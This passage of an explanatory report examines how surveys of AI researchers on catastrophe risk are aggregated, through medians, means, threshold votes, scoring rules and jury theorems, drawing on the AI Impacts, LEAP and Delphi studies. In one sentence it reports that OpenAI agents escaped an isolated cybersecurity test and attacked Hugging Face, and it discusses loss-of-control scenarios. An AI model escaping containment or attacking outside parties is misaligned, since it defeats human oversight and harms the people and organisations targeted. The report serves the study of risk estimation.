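# Majority votes and pooled probabilities in group judgments of AI catastrophe risk

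## Votes, credences and the people who have been asked

A group judgment of AI catastrophe risk is a single answer that represents many people's views on how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. The people are usually AI researchers or forecasters. Some surveys ask about events that kill a million people or more, others about human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own affairs. Such events have no precedent, so nobody can work out their probability from past frequencies. Governments, companies and journalists therefore turn to people who know the field. Those people disagree, often by a factor of a hundred or more, so someone has to combine their views into one usable answer.

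A group can vote or combine its members' probability estimates, and the choice matters more than one might expect. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, asked machine-learning researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A reporter could accurately write that most researchers think it will not happen, since about three quarters of them put the chance below 25%, that half of them put it at 10% or more, or that their average estimate is 18%. A reader who saw only one of these statements would get a quite different picture from a reader who saw only another.

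### Credences, odds and averages

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1 or, more often, as a percentage. Somebody with a credence of 10% in a claim thinks it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. The Czech technology site SMARTmania quotes two researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about one half and compares it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. A person can think an event improbable and still find its probability alarming, and a credence can convey this, but a yes-or-no answer can't.

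A credence can also be expressed as odds or log-odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A credence of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, and a credence of 50% gives odds of 1. Log-odds in this report are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The scale is symmetrical around 50%, so 10% has log-odds of −2.20 and 90% has +2.20. Probabilities of 0% and 100% have no log-odds, because the odds at 0% are zero, which has no logarithm, and the odds at 100% would require dividing by zero.

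Converting to log-odds stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Moves from 1% to 2% and from 50% to 51% are both changes of one percentage point, but the first adds 0.70 to the log-odds and the second adds 0.04. Which scale better measures how far apart two people are depends on the purpose, but Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is a good reason to take log-odds seriously. Under this rule, evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds, wherever they started. It therefore adds the same amount to everybody's log-odds, while the change in percentage points depends on the starting credence.

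The mean of a set of numbers is their sum divided by how many there are. The median is the middle number when they are put in order. If three people give 2%, 5% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19%. If the third person changes her answer to 80%, the mean rises to 29% and the median stays at 5%. Surveys of catastrophe risk nearly always have many low answers and a few high ones, so the mean is well above the median.

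### Three kinds of vote

An event vote is a yes/no vote on whether the catastrophe will happen, for example "Will AI cause human extinction?" A threshold vote is a yes/no vote on whether its probability reaches a stated level, for example "Is the probability that AI will cause human extinction at least 10%?" A policy vote is a yes/no vote on an action, for example "Should governments slow the development of the most capable AI systems?"

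One person can give different answers to these questions without changing her view. Someone whose credence is exactly 10%, and who says yes to an event only when she thinks it more likely than not, votes no on the first question and yes on the second. Her credence alone doesn't settle her answer to the third, which depends on what she thinks would be lost by slowing down and how much it would help. The questions also differ in what would make a yes correct, so a majority on one is poor evidence about a majority on another.

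If people vote as their stated credences imply, a list of those credences is enough to work out how an event vote or a threshold vote would have gone. A survey that collected only probabilities can therefore support the headline "most say no". The result of a policy vote can't be worked out this way, so somebody has to ask people how they would vote.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The questions have changed little, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes those in the third round as nearly identical to the earlier ones. This makes the series unusually useful, since most polls of experts on AI risk are run only once and use their own definitions.

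For the fourth round, AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. In all, 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at these venues.

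AI Impacts gathered the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The respondents answered before OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and before Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slower pace that September. SMARTmania describes both developments. Opinion may well have shifted since the survey.

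The general question on catastrophe asked respondents how likely they thought it was that advances in AI would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because the question covers both outcomes, a respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely but expects people to lose control of their societies for good can give a high number. Portfolio rightly warns against reading the results as probabilities of extinction alone.

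On this question the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. AI Impacts also asked two variants, and the 1,489 answers to all three versions had a mean of 18.2%. Of these answers, 51% were 10% or higher and 26% were 25% or higher. The commentator Richard Hanania, in his newsletter article *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers put the probability at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

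The mean answer was 18%, but at least half of that came from the highest quarter of respondents. The lowest quarter gave at most 1%, the next at most 10%, and the third at most 25%. If everyone in those three quarters had answered at the top of their range, they would have contributed 9 percentage points to the mean. The remaining 9 points or so must come from the highest quarter, whose average answer was therefore at least 37%. This does not make the mean wrong, but "the average researcher says 18%" is a poor description of a typical researcher.

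The result of a threshold vote can also depend on whether the motion includes the threshold itself. A motion worded "at least 10%" passes with 51%. People asked for a probability they cannot calculate tend to give round numbers such as 10%, and if even one respondent in fifty answered exactly 10%, a motion worded "more than 10%" would fail.

Hanania concludes from the spread that the field cannot agree on anything, which overstates a real disagreement. He also points to a 2022 chart in which experts' probabilities of extinction by 2100 run from 0.1% to 100% and are spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale, which would mean roughly as many answers between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models, reports that researchers' answers to it ran from 0% to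 100%. But about three quarters of the respondents in 2024 agreed that the probability was below 25%, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety, or much more.

The researchers did split on the pace of development. AI Impacts asked which global speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. The question resembles a policy vote, although being optimistic about a slower world is not the same as supporting a law to bring it about. A single pooled probability would not have predicted that the same researchers would give one action a wide majority and reach no majority on another.

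### How the wording moves the numbers

The 2023 round shows most clearly how wording affects the answers. AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and reported them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the general question, from 1,321 answers. A version that limited the question to the next hundred years also had a median of 5%. Yet the share of respondents above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the version, so the median must have been at least 10% on at least one wording. A majority vote on whether the risk exceeds 10% would therefore have passed on some versions and failed on others.

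A different kind of question gave an even lower figure. AI Impacts asked how good or bad for humans high-level machine intelligence would be, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and had respondents spread their probability over a range of outcomes. 38% put 10% or more on "extremely bad", for which the questionnaire gave human extinction as an example. Some difference is unsurprising, since this question assumes that such machines exist and names a different outcome. Still, the same community looks much more worried when a question focuses on extinction than when extinction is the last item on a list.

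IFLScience, a popular science site, mistakenly reported the 2023 result as a mean prediction of 5%. That was the median, and the mean was more than three times as high. Anyone who compared the article with a later report of an 18% mean would wrongly conclude that researchers' fears had more than tripled in a year.

From 2023 to 2024, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by about two points. If many respondents choose round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median jumps from one to the next, and a modest shift of opinion near the middle can be enough to double it. The mean moves more smoothly but depends heavily on the highest answers. A cautious reading is that concern grew somewhat among the researchers who replied.

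Wording has large effects elsewhere in the survey too, which suggests that the catastrophe questions are not a special case. In the 2024 round, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the date was 2098. The researchers who ran the survey did not find a clear explanation for the 56-year gap.

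A stated probability also doesn't measure how much somebody worries. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents rated the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, as a substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main worry. Portfolio reports both results and treats them as consistent with the figures on extinction. That seems right, since a person can assign 10% to a catastrophe and still spend most days worrying about something else. It can therefore be true both that 3% of AI researchers worry most about extinction and that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment.

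Who is asked can matter more than all of this. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, researchers asked the audience an adapted version of the 2023 question before the discussion began. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the AI researchers' 5% median mainly to who chose to attend, along with the word "unimpeded" in the adapted question, the use of bands instead of free answers, and the two years that had passed. Critics have made a milder complaint about AI Impacts. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned toward an alarmist view. It discussed the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI with nuclear weapons among the threats to humanity's existence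 and whose critics say it distracts from present harms such as discrimination. A sponsor's views alone prove little about a survey's answers, but nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, so it is fair to ask who did.

### An invented panel of five

The table below shows an invented panel of five people, small enough that readers can follow each method of combining opinions by hand. Each member gives a credence in the outcome described in the AI Impacts question, which is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

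| Member | Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| B | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| C | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| D | 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| E | 55% | 11 to 9 | +0.20 |

The members' credences match the survey of December 2024 in two respects. B, C and D have credences equal to the survey's three quartiles, 1%, 10% and 25%, and the mean of all five credences is 18.2%, the same as the mean of the pooled answers. Given the other four credences, this mean requires E's to be about 55%, which happens to make E the only member who thinks the catastrophe more likely than not.

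A panel of five cannot reproduce the spread of answers from the survey's 1,489 respondents. Three of the five members (60%) give a probability of 10% or higher, compared with 51% of respondents, and two (40%) give 25% or higher, compared with 26%. No panel member gives 0% or 100%, although real respondents have given both. These are reasons not to treat a result for the panel as a result for AI researchers.

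Member A's credence is the least constrained of the five. Any number from 0% to 1% would fit the quartiles and barely change the mean. If A had said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the mean would have fallen by less than 0.02 percentage points, but A's log-odds would have dropped from −6.91 to −9.21.

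## Choosing the question: what would make the group's answer correct

Anyone who wants one answer from the invented panel has to decide what would make that answer correct. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, uses the philosopher Christian List's distinction between two kinds of group opinion. An aggregate opinion summarizes what the members think, while a corporate opinion belongs to the group itself, considered as an agent in its own right.

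A summary is correct if it describes the members accurately. For example, the statement that three of the five panel members give a probability of 10% or more will stay true whatever AI goes on to do. A corporate opinion is about AI, so it can be wrong even if it represents every member faithfully. Readers of expert surveys usually want to learn about AI, but the figures they see are facts about experts. To treat such a figure as a judgment about AI, they need a truth target, the fact that would make the group's answer correct or incorrect.

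### Four possible truth targets

The simplest candidate is the event itself, such as whether AI will cause human extinction. In an event vote, the group's answer is correct if it matches what happens, and almost everybody accepts that there is, or eventually will be, a fact of the matter. But the answer can be hard to check. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will survive to confirm that a yes answer was correct. Nobody can ever confirm a no answer if the question has no deadline, because the catastrophe might still happen.

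An objective chance is a probability that exists in the world, independent of anyone's opinion. An atom of radium-226 has a 50% chance of decaying within about 1,600 years, and physicists can check this by counting decays in a large sample. Some philosophers think that one-off events such as wars have chances too. Others accept chances only in settings like quantum physics, and a strict determinist would say that the chance of an AI catastrophe is already either 0 or 1. Nobody can rerun the century many times to measure that chance. A threshold vote or a pooled probability could aim at an objective chance, but the chance would presumably change with every important decision about AI, so the question would have to specify the moment at which the chance holds.

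The evidential probability is the probability that the available evidence supports, whatever anyone believes. If it exists, five people who have the same evidence but credences ranging from 0.1% to 55% cannot all be reasoning well. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of friends who split a restaurant bill evenly. If one works out a share of $43 and another $45, at least one has made a mistake.

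Philosophers disagree about whether the same evidence can justify different credences in a claim. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) sets out both positions and leaves the dispute open. The uniqueness thesis, which Richard Feldman first defended for plain belief, holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to a claim. Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz defend it by arguing that people who respond to evidence in the same way can rely on one another's testimony and share the work of finding things out. Permissivists hold that different credences can be fully rational on the same evidence. L. J. Savage, an early advocate of the subjective view of probability, wrote in 1954 that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in their confidence.

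Permissivists can cite disagreement about AI in support of their view. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers checked it.) This observation is consistent with permissivism but doesn't establish it, since some of these people may be reasoning badly.

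A mild permissivism would still leave many threshold votes with a correct answer. Suppose the evidence permits any credence from 3% to 30%. Then "at least 1%" is correct and "at least 50%" is incorrect for every rational voter, and only thresholds inside the permitted range have no single answer. But surveys of AI researchers make 10% the most interesting threshold, and it could easily lie inside that range. Future events won't reveal an evidential probability either. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, someone can still think that the evidence in 2026 supported 10%, and the only check on that view is further argument about the evidence.

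The last candidate is the correct policy, the target of a policy vote. A policy can be correct only if some way of weighing safety against other goods is better than the alternatives, or at least if the voters share one. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast can reach different conclusions, as when a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security risks against innovation differently. Events also do not clearly show which policy was correct. If governments slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, nobody will see what would have happened without the slowdown.

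### How an event can grade a credence

One argument for voting is that a yes/no question has a right answer, whereas nobody can say what the right answer to "how likely?" would be. This is a fair argument for the event vote, but not for the threshold vote, which is also a yes/no question but depends on a fact about a probability. It is also a weak argument against credences, because they can be scored by whether the event happens, without reference to a true probability.

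The tool for this is a proper scoring rule, a penalty for probability forecasts that is smallest on average for a forecaster who states what she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows what each member of the invented panel would score.

| Member | Credence | Penalty if the catastrophe happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
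|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 |
| B | 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 |
| C | 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| D | 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| E | 55% | 0.203 | 0.303 |

Suppose a forecaster's credence is b and she states the probability q. She expects a penalty of b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q², which simplifies to (q − b)² + b(1 − b). Her choice of q affects only (q − b)², which is smallest when q equals b. So C, whose credence is 10%, expects a penalty of 0.09 if she says 10%, 0.10 if she plays the risk down to 0%, and 0.1125 if she exaggerates it to 25%.

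Not every penalty has this property. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring, C would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying 0%. She would do best to round her credence down to 0%, and E to round hers up to 100%. An event vote in effect collects these rounded answers. It has the same target as a credence but loses the difference between A, who thinks a catastrophe nearly impossible, and D, who gives it one chance in four.

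This calculation doesn't use a true probability. The forecaster needs her own credence to choose an answer, and the judge needs the outcome to grade it. But a single grade is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A will have the best score on the panel if there is no catastrophe, but no catastrophe would be the likely outcome even if the evidence had supported 25% all along. Scores become informative over many forecasts, and the discussion of track records covers whether scores on short-range questions carry over to long-range ones.

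A similar device can make a threshold vote possible to score for those who reject evidential probabilities. Suppose a voter receives a penalty of 0.1 for a yes if the catastrophe doesn't happen and 0.9 for a no if it does. Someone with credence b expects a penalty of 0.1(1 − b) for voting yes and 0.9b for voting no, so yes is the better vote exactly when b is above 10%. Votes can then be scored by whether the catastrophe happens, but a yes becomes a decision to risk a false alarm in order to avoid a missed catastrophe nine times as bad, which is closer to a policy judgment than to a claim about probability.

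The choice of target also matters for jury theorems, the mathematical results on when majorities tend to be right. These theorems start from each voter's probability of voting correctly, which is undefined without a truth target.

### Which catastrophe, by when, and under what policy

People who agree that the group should predict the event itself must still specify which event. The general AI Impacts question covers extinction or disempowerment and has no deadline or assumptions about what governments will do. Two other recent projects made different choices on all of these points.

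Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a method in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise. The experts spread their probability over five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, as well as forecasters with strong records on geopolitical questions. Its ninth wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period.

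| Survey | Catastrophe | Deadline | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | No new AI-specific safeguards | Mean 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", one of 24 risks |
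| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |

These events only partly overlap. A permanent takeover that kills no one counts as a catastrophe for AI Impacts but not for LEAP. An AI-assisted pandemic that kills a billion people, after which humanity recovers, counts for LEAP but not for AI Impacts. The Delphi threshold is far lower. In MIT FutureTech's published version of the scale, experts who foresaw several types of harm were to use the most severe level that any one type reached, so a financial loss with no deaths could qualify.

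Losses of $100 billion are also conceivable. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five such years would total about $100 billion, whether or not AI was involved. LEAP used the same dollar figure in defining a much more modest "harm event" as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, warning that the examples at one level of their scale may not be equally bad and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also say that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. The study's main finding, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, depends on that line.

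The deadline also has a large effect. If AI progresses rapidly, LEAP's median expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. The Delphi study's 21.5%, also for a deadline around 2030, is more than 20 times LEAP's rapid-progress figure for that year and more than 250 times its slow-progress one. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with medians and one group of experts with another, but most of it probably comes from the Delphi study's lower threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, compared with some 800 million deaths in LEAP.

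The answer format can affect people's estimates even when the event and date stay fixed. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, cites a 2023 survey by the same institute. Respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and offered comparisons such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. One of the LEAP researchers replied that this reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities, which is a different problem from question phrasing. The gap is still a reason to doubt whether a panel member like A really means 0.1%.

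The answer also depends on which policies the question assumes. The Delphi experts gave one set of answers for business as usual, in which organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no AI-specific safeguards, and another for a world with pragmatic safeguards. With the safeguards, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. AI Impacts leaves the assumption to the respondent, so a researcher who expects governments to act in time may answer 5%, and a colleague who agrees with her about the technology but expects no action may answer 30%. Averaging the two mixes a disagreement about politics into an estimate that readers will take to be about AI. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because a decision-maker can learn little from an unconditional 20% about whether a given action would change it. But only one policy will be tried,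 so nobody will be able to score the forecasts made for the others.

All this makes it risky to pool estimates from different sources. Pettigrew shows what can go wrong with three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. One person gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. Another gives 20% and 60% to the first two and leaves the third blank. Averaging the numbers given yields 15%, 50% and 50%, which add up to 115%. The second person's answers commit her to 20% for the missing outcome, and filling that in brings the averages to 15%, 50% and 35%. The gaps in the surveys in the table can't be filled this way, because a credence of 10% in extinction or disempowerment doesn't commit anybody to a particular credence in a million deaths by 2030.

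### Why a share of voters is not a probability

In an event vote, one of the invented panel's five members would vote yes, a share of 20%. This is close to the panel's mean credence of 18.2% only by coincidence. If all five members had a credence of 40%, the share voting yes would be 0%, and if all five had 60%, it would be 100%. The share depends on how many members' credences are above the threshold for voting yes, not on how far they are from it.

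Threshold results can be misread in the same way. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe with 10 million deaths or more. Neither number is the group's probability of that catastrophe. If the 40% all answered exactly 5% and everyone else answered 0%, the mean would be 2%. If the 40% were certain of catastrophe and everyone else answered just under 5%, the mean would be almost 43%.

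The Forecasting Research Institute itself published a predicted share as a probability in November 2025. This matters for catastrophe estimates because LEAP's ninth wave gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress, and combining them requires the probability of each scenario. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which presented earlier LEAP results, appeared to supply these probabilities. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of a "slow" one.

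The experts had answered a different question. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. So the 23% was the experts' average prediction of the share of panelists who would pick "rapid". According to a footnote, the researchers averaged the answers because respondents had assigned probabilities that sum to 100%. Vote shares also sum to 100%, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed.

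The forum critique first objected to the omission of the words "best matching" and to the scenarios themselves, because its author considered even the slowest one close to human-level AI. On 20 November the critic added that a predicted vote share isn't a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that she has a 55% chance of winning the election. By 2 December the institute had changed its wording, and the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The question and the number are the same as before.

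Two invented forecasters show how much the difference can matter. One thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The share she expects to choose "rapid" is therefore 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%. The other thinks rapid progress is 40% likely but that the panel will be slow to recognise it, so he expects 50% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. His expected share is also 23%. Someone who saw only their answers couldn't tell that he considers rapid progress four times as likely as she does.

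The researcher who replied to the critique defended the method on the grounds that a question about what a panel will say can be scored in 2030, which gives experts a reason to take care, whereas people may never agree on which scenario really came about. The critic responded with the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland has erupted again. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should apparently answer 100%. If the penalty is the squared error, however, her best answer is 51%, which matches her probability.

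The volcano case works only because volcanologists would be nearly unanimous and nearly always right. Scenarios of AI progress are much more open to dispute. The same researcher mentioned that some panel members believed the slow scenario had already arrived. The defence justifies asking the question, but not reading the answers as probabilities of the scenarios.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later question that avoids the problem. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. A vote still decides the outcome, but the outcome is yes or no, and each expert gives the probability of a yes. Because the forecast is about the panel's verdict, an expert who thinks the panel gullible can give a high number without expecting artificial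 general intelligence to exist.

### Asking in parts

An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe usually has several steps, and a group can judge each step or judge the conclusion directly. Suppose three judges consider two premises. The capability premise is that AI systems able to overpower humanity will exist by 2100. The control premise is that people would be unable to control such systems. All three judges regard the premises as independent, so each judge's credence in both is the product of their credences in each. The table gives each judge's votes, with credences in brackets.

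| | Capability premise | Control premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes (0.9) | yes (0.9) | yes (0.81) |
| Judge 2 | yes (0.9) | no (0.1) | no (0.09) |
| Judge 3 | no (0.1) | yes (0.9) | no (0.09) |
| Group | yes, 2 to 1 (mean 0.63) | yes, 2 to 1 (mean 0.63) | no, 2 to 1 (mean 0.33) |

Majorities accept the capability premise and the control premise, but a majority rejects their conjunction, so the group is inconsistent even though each of the three judges is consistent. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager introduced this problem in 1986 as the doctrinal paradox. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a 2002 theorem by Christian List and Philip Pettit, which shows that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No rule that always turns the members' judgments into consistent and complete group judgments can also meet a set of reasonable requirements, such as giving every member the same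 influence. Letting one judge decide everything would guarantee consistency, but it would leave little reason to have a group.

Averaging credences does not remove the difference. The mean credence in the conjunction is 33%, but multiplying the mean credences in the premises gives 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%. The first figure is lower because the judges who accept one premise tend to doubt the other. If two judges gave 0.9 to both premises and one gave 0.1 to both, the premise means would again be 63% and their product 40%, but the mean credence in the conjunction would rise to 54%. So asking about the premises separately can make a group either more or less alarmed.

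When the same experts judge every premise, averaging their answers to the whole question seems the better default, because it keeps each expert's view of how the premises combine. The result also doesn't depend on how an analyst divides up the argument. Aggregating premise by premise has a stronger case when experts know about different premises. An engineer may have good reasons for her credence in the capability premise but only a guess about control, and her probability for both premises together would include that guess. A group that has to give reasons for its conclusion may also prefer to aggregate premise by premise, since a panel that endorses both premises but denies what follows from them will find its position hard to explain.

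A group can also reject every particular route to an outcome and still accept the outcome. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss an example by Alvin Goldman in which 20 of a museum's 100 guards believe that Albert is planning a theft, another 20 believe it of Bernard and another 20 of Cecil. Sixty guards therefore believe that some guard is planning a theft, although 80 do not believe it of Albert, and the same is true of Bernard and Cecil. Votes on AI catastrophe could go the same way if some experts expected engineered pandemics, others war and others a loss of control. An organiser who put only the separate scenarios to a vote would report that the group expected none of them.

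Experts in the Delphi study estimated the probability of catastrophe from each of 24 risks separately, and these estimates can't simply be combined into an overall probability. Under business as usual, 18 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe and the other six had more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 89%. But they overlap: Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the overlap were complete, the probability would be that of the likeliest risk, "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%. To narrow the range between those extremes, the researchers would have had to ask the experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

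## Taking a majority vote

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known argument for trusting majorities in 1785. He considered voters who choose between two answers, one of them correct, and worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. His argument doesn't support an event vote on AI catastrophe. It can support a threshold vote, but only under an assumption that the votes alone can't confirm.

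### Condorcet's jury theorem

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann state the theorem with two assumptions. Independence means that learning whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. Competence means that every voter has the same probability of voting correctly, and that it is above one half. If both hold, then among groups of odd size, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

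For an odd number n of voters, the majority is right when at least (n + 1)/2 of them are. The probability of this is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. Take three voters who are each right with probability 0.6. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Five such voters reach 68.3%. With 101 voters the sum has 51 terms, and the majority is right about 98% of the time.

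Adding two voters to an odd-numbered group can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote and both newcomers oppose it. If each voter has probability p = 0.6 of being right, the original group is right by one vote 1.5 times as often as it is wrong by one vote. But the two newcomers are 2.25 times as likely to both be right (0.36) as to both be wrong (0.16). They therefore correct a wrong majority 1.5 times as often as they overturn a right one, so the larger group is right more often.

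When p is below one half, the same reasoning shows that a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. If each of the 101 voters is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right about 2% of the time. In a large enough group, the majority is almost certain to be wrong even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

Adding less competent members can also make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose one expert is right with probability 0.9, and an organiser adds two colleagues who are each right with probability 0.6. If the three vote independently, their majority is right only 79% of the time, less often than the expert alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann see this as the main threat to the claim that larger groups are more reliable. They also point out that an organiser may not know who the better judges are, and that stand-ins for competence, such as a university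 degree, can be misleading. That is a reasonable argument for a broad panel when nobody can identify the expert.

### Why more voters don't help an event vote

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% probability of catastrophe, and every member of a group interprets it correctly. Each member has a credence of 10% and votes no, because they think a catastrophe is less likely than not. The majority votes no, whatever the group's size. Across many such cases, the majority would be right 90% of the time but would fail to predict any of the catastrophes.

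The majority is right with probability 0.9, the same as each voter, because the voters are all right together or all wrong together. Under Condorcet's theorem, three voters with that competence would have a correct majority 97.2% of the time if their votes were independent. A secret ballot would not make these votes independent, because members who respond sensibly to the same evidence will vote alike even without influencing one another.

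Later versions of the theorem handle such cases by considering a voter's competence separately in each state of the world, meaning each possible fact that would make an answer correct. Her overall competence is the average across these states, weighted by their probability.

| State of the world | Probability | Chance that one voter is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
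| No catastrophe | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 90% | 90% |

The state-by-state theorem requires voters to be independent given the state, and to be right more often than not in every state. In a trial, each judge must be more likely than not to convict a guilty defendant and more likely than not to acquit an innocent one. If nine defendants in ten are innocent, a judge who acquits everybody is right 90% of the time, but a majority vote of a hundred such judges would still acquit every guilty defendant. Similarly, voters who say no to every improbable catastrophe will usually be right, but their majority vote will miss any catastrophe that does occur.

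The result does not require identical members. Suppose each member votes yes with probability 5% if no catastrophe is coming and 15% if one is, because a few people notice warning signs or are more pessimistic. Given whether a catastrophe is coming, the members vote independently.

| Number of voters | Majority right if no catastrophe | Majority right if catastrophe | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
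| 1 | 95% | 15% | 87% |
| 3 | 99% | 6% | 90% |
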